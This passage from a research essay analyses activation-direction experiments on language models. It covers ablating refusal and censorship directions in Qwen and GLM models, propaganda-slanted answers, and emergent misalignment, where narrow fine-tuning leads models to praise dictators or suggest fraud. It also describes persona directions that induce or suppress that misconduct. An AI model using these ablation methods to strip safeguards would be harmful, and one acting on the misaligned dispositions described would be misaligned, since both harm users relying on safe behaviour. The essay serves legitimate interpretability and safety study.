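The edit added only two accurate answers. These models had refused between 4% and 10% of a similar set of questions before the edit, so there was little censorship to remove. The result is decent evidence that the edit left their knowledge of the events intact, but it doesn't show that refusals had been blocking much of that knowledge.

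After the edit, Qwen3 8B substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign. Frank reports a confabulation rate of 72%. In the published breakdown, 39% of answers described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 14% lost the topic in generic filler, so the 72% seems to include the filler.

Frank's explanation is that Qwen3's political direction also carried facts about the events, so the model lost the facts along with the censorship. That seems plausible, since the direction may well have picked up some of the subject matter, as refusal directions can. But the edit was also much stronger than ordinary ablation, which subtracts an activation's component along the direction once, leaving 0. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times that component. At 20, a component of 1 becomes −19. The breakdown pools answers from different strengths. However, strength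 alone can't explain the invented events, since none appeared when Frank edited the model along its safety direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests.

Qwen3's censorship may also not be a single disposition. A direction computed from questions about Tiananmen cut refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, but one computed from questions on eight topics cut refusals across those topics only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. If a single disposition caused all the refusals, a wider range of examples should have helped to isolate it. The model may instead have learned a separate response to each topic.

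### Political and safety directions

Frank tested whether five models censor politics with the same machinery they use to refuse harmful requests. Frank compared each model's political direction with its safety direction, using 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for the latter. In the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and 01.AI, the two directions were close to perpendicular at every depth, with cosine similarities between −0.14 and 0.06. In Zhipu's GLM-4, the similarity was 0.93 in early layers, fell to 0.19 by layers 20–24 and was slightly negative after that.

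Measurements like these depend heavily on the prompts, so they don't establish that Zhipu's GLM-4 has one mechanism for both and the other models have two. When Frank computed the political direction from a broader set of questions, GLM-4's early similarity dropped from 0.93 to 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. The estimate for 01.AI's Yi model fell from 0.83, based on only eight pairs of safety prompts, to 0.06 with the larger set.

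Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent behaviour either. Frank reports that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3 8B removed political censorship, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.05. The removal is uncertain, because 35% of the model's answers after this edit were still refusals and 23% were evasive.

### Slanted answers in place of refusals

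Frank's most useful finding about modularity may come from a test that involved no model editing. Frank asked successive models in Alibaba's Qwen family 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
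| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% in Qwen3 to zero in Qwen3.5, and the slant reached the top of the scale. The same models scored about 1 on that scale for matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings.

The trend is only suggestive because it comes from four models and 16 questions. The judge also tends to label answers as politically evasive when people don't. In a separate set of answers, a human rater agreed with only 14 of its 43 evasive labels. But human raters found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to a larger set of Chinese questions, so the slant isn't just an artefact of the judge.

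Someone who tried to uncensor Qwen3.5 by looking for refusals on these questions would find nothing to ablate, and the model would keep giving slanted answers. A disposition can therefore persist in a model that never refuses, which is evidence against treating refusal as the place where a model's dispositions are stored. A gate that only chooses between refusing and answering is also too simple for political topics. Frank describes a learned "routing" step that can lead to a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one.

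The slant doesn't look much like a value, though, because a commitment to the government's version of events shouldn't depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, another of Zhipu's models, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions on some of the same topics in Chinese.

### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in other areas, involves a broader disposition. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning chat models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a preregistered set of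 48.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and that it didn't arise when the code was secure or when the prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material. The second control suggests that the models learned something from the apparent intent behind the code, but its result doesn't always hold. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5 14B on each version, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the educational version.

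Betley and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These models showed little of the broader change. The models trained on insecure code did show it, but they still refused many harmful requests. If the payroll clerk asked for help embezzling, the compliant model would probably help, while the insecure-code model might well decline. But if her colleague asked how to earn some extra money, the insecure-code model would be more likely to suggest fraud.

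This has the form of a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and behaving well otherwise. It is good evidence that a model can lose either one without the other, and it counts against the premise that refusal expresses a model's concern about wrongdoing. If it did, a model that volunteers criminal schemes should have stopped refusing to help with them. The result fits the gate reading better, since a habit of declining certain requests could survive a change in the model's other conduct.

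This result does not show that refusal and good conduct are separate parts. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and the two groups of models learned from quite different examples, so each group may have learned a response that suited its own training data, even if both responses rely on many of the same mechanisms. The separation is also incomplete, because "many" refusals does not mean all of them. Training each kind of model on several amounts of data would show whether the pattern depends on how much training the models received.

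The comparison also concerns models that *learned* to comply, and ablating the refusal direction might have a different effect. A researcher could ask a model the same eight questions before and after ablating its refusal direction. If the gate reading is right, misaligned answers should increase no more than they do when random directions are ablated.

### A shared direction for misconduct

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction could increase or reduce the misconduct of these models. They computed it much like the refusal direction, by comparing average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Models trained on different bad datasets had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

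Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that those datasets were too alike. In the examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, someone asks for advice and gets a poor answer. Li and colleagues computed directions from models trained on a wider range of data and averaged the similarities between those directions over layers.

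| Base model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

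The aesthetic preferences included a harmless fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the direction they produced was closer to the one for bad medical advice than was the direction from the same medical advice in a different format. Calling these "misalignment directions" may therefore be an overstatement. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) similarly notes that its own misalignment direction may also capture differences in the content or style of the answers.

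Li and colleagues then ablated directions in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Two "broadly misaligned" models can evidently have different things wrong with them.

The misconduct also spreads unevenly. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training prompts. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. Models that were instead instructed to act evil showed no consistent trend like this. So the training probably didn't replace one value with another that governed everything the model did.

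### Adding and removing a persona

Nadaf's results give more support to a common structure. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. This gave a small set of "persona" directions for each of four domains, and those sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Nadaf extracted the directions before the model received any bad training.

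| Intervention on Qwen2.5 14B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Persona directions erased throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions erased throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the model without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

The answers produced by adding the persona directions were at least 98% coherent. Adding a few directions can therefore make a well-behaved model behave badly while it still writes coherently. This is the best support in these experiments for the view that values are modular. Giving reckless advice to people who asked for ordinary help is also much closer to acting on bad values than failing to refuse is.

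Removing the disposition was harder. Erasing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misconduct, whereas erasing one refusal direction can stop most refusals. Three permanent edits to the weights also failed. In one test, Nadaf removed the directions from weights that write to the residual stream, then added them back to the activations. The misconduct returned when they were added at the same strength that produced it in the unedited model. This test is demanding, however. A model without refusals might also start refusing again if the refusal vector were added, because the layers that read it would still be there.

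Erasing the directions during training worked completely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. Nadaf can't tell whether the edit removed a disposition to misbehave or the capacity to represent a bad character. In a related experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a set of directions associated with the misconduct. This reduced the misconduct somewhat, but it also cut the model's score for portraying a capable bad adviser on request from 9.31 to 3.50. With the same restriction on random directions, the score was 9.56. An actor who gave up being cruel would still know how to play a villain, so an edit that changed only a value should have spared this ability.

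The method of intervention also affects the result. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that steered a smaller model away from its persona direction during training instead of erasing the direction. This raised misconduct from 24% to 51%. Nadaf's own experiments all used one model.

### What a broad direction implies

The modular-values reading predicts that each edit will change one value and spare the rest, but editing a direction that controls broad misconduct changes many values at once. When the persona directions make a model careless about medicine, they also make it less scrupulous about money. If such a direction is a separable part of the model, it is closer to the model's whole character than to any one value. A developer couldn't use it to make a model more honest without also changing how the model handled private medical records.

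That is still a kind of modularity, because good or bad character might be separable from intelligence even if honesty isn't separable from kindness. But the entangled reading explains the breadth more naturally. Cho and colleagues suggest that the effects of training on one kind of harm spread to others because the model already represents different kinds of value close together, and they plan to test this. If they are right, the effects of the same narrow training should spread further in a model that confuses different kinds of goodness, such as OLMo 3.1 32B, than in one that keeps them apart, such as GPT-OSS 20B.
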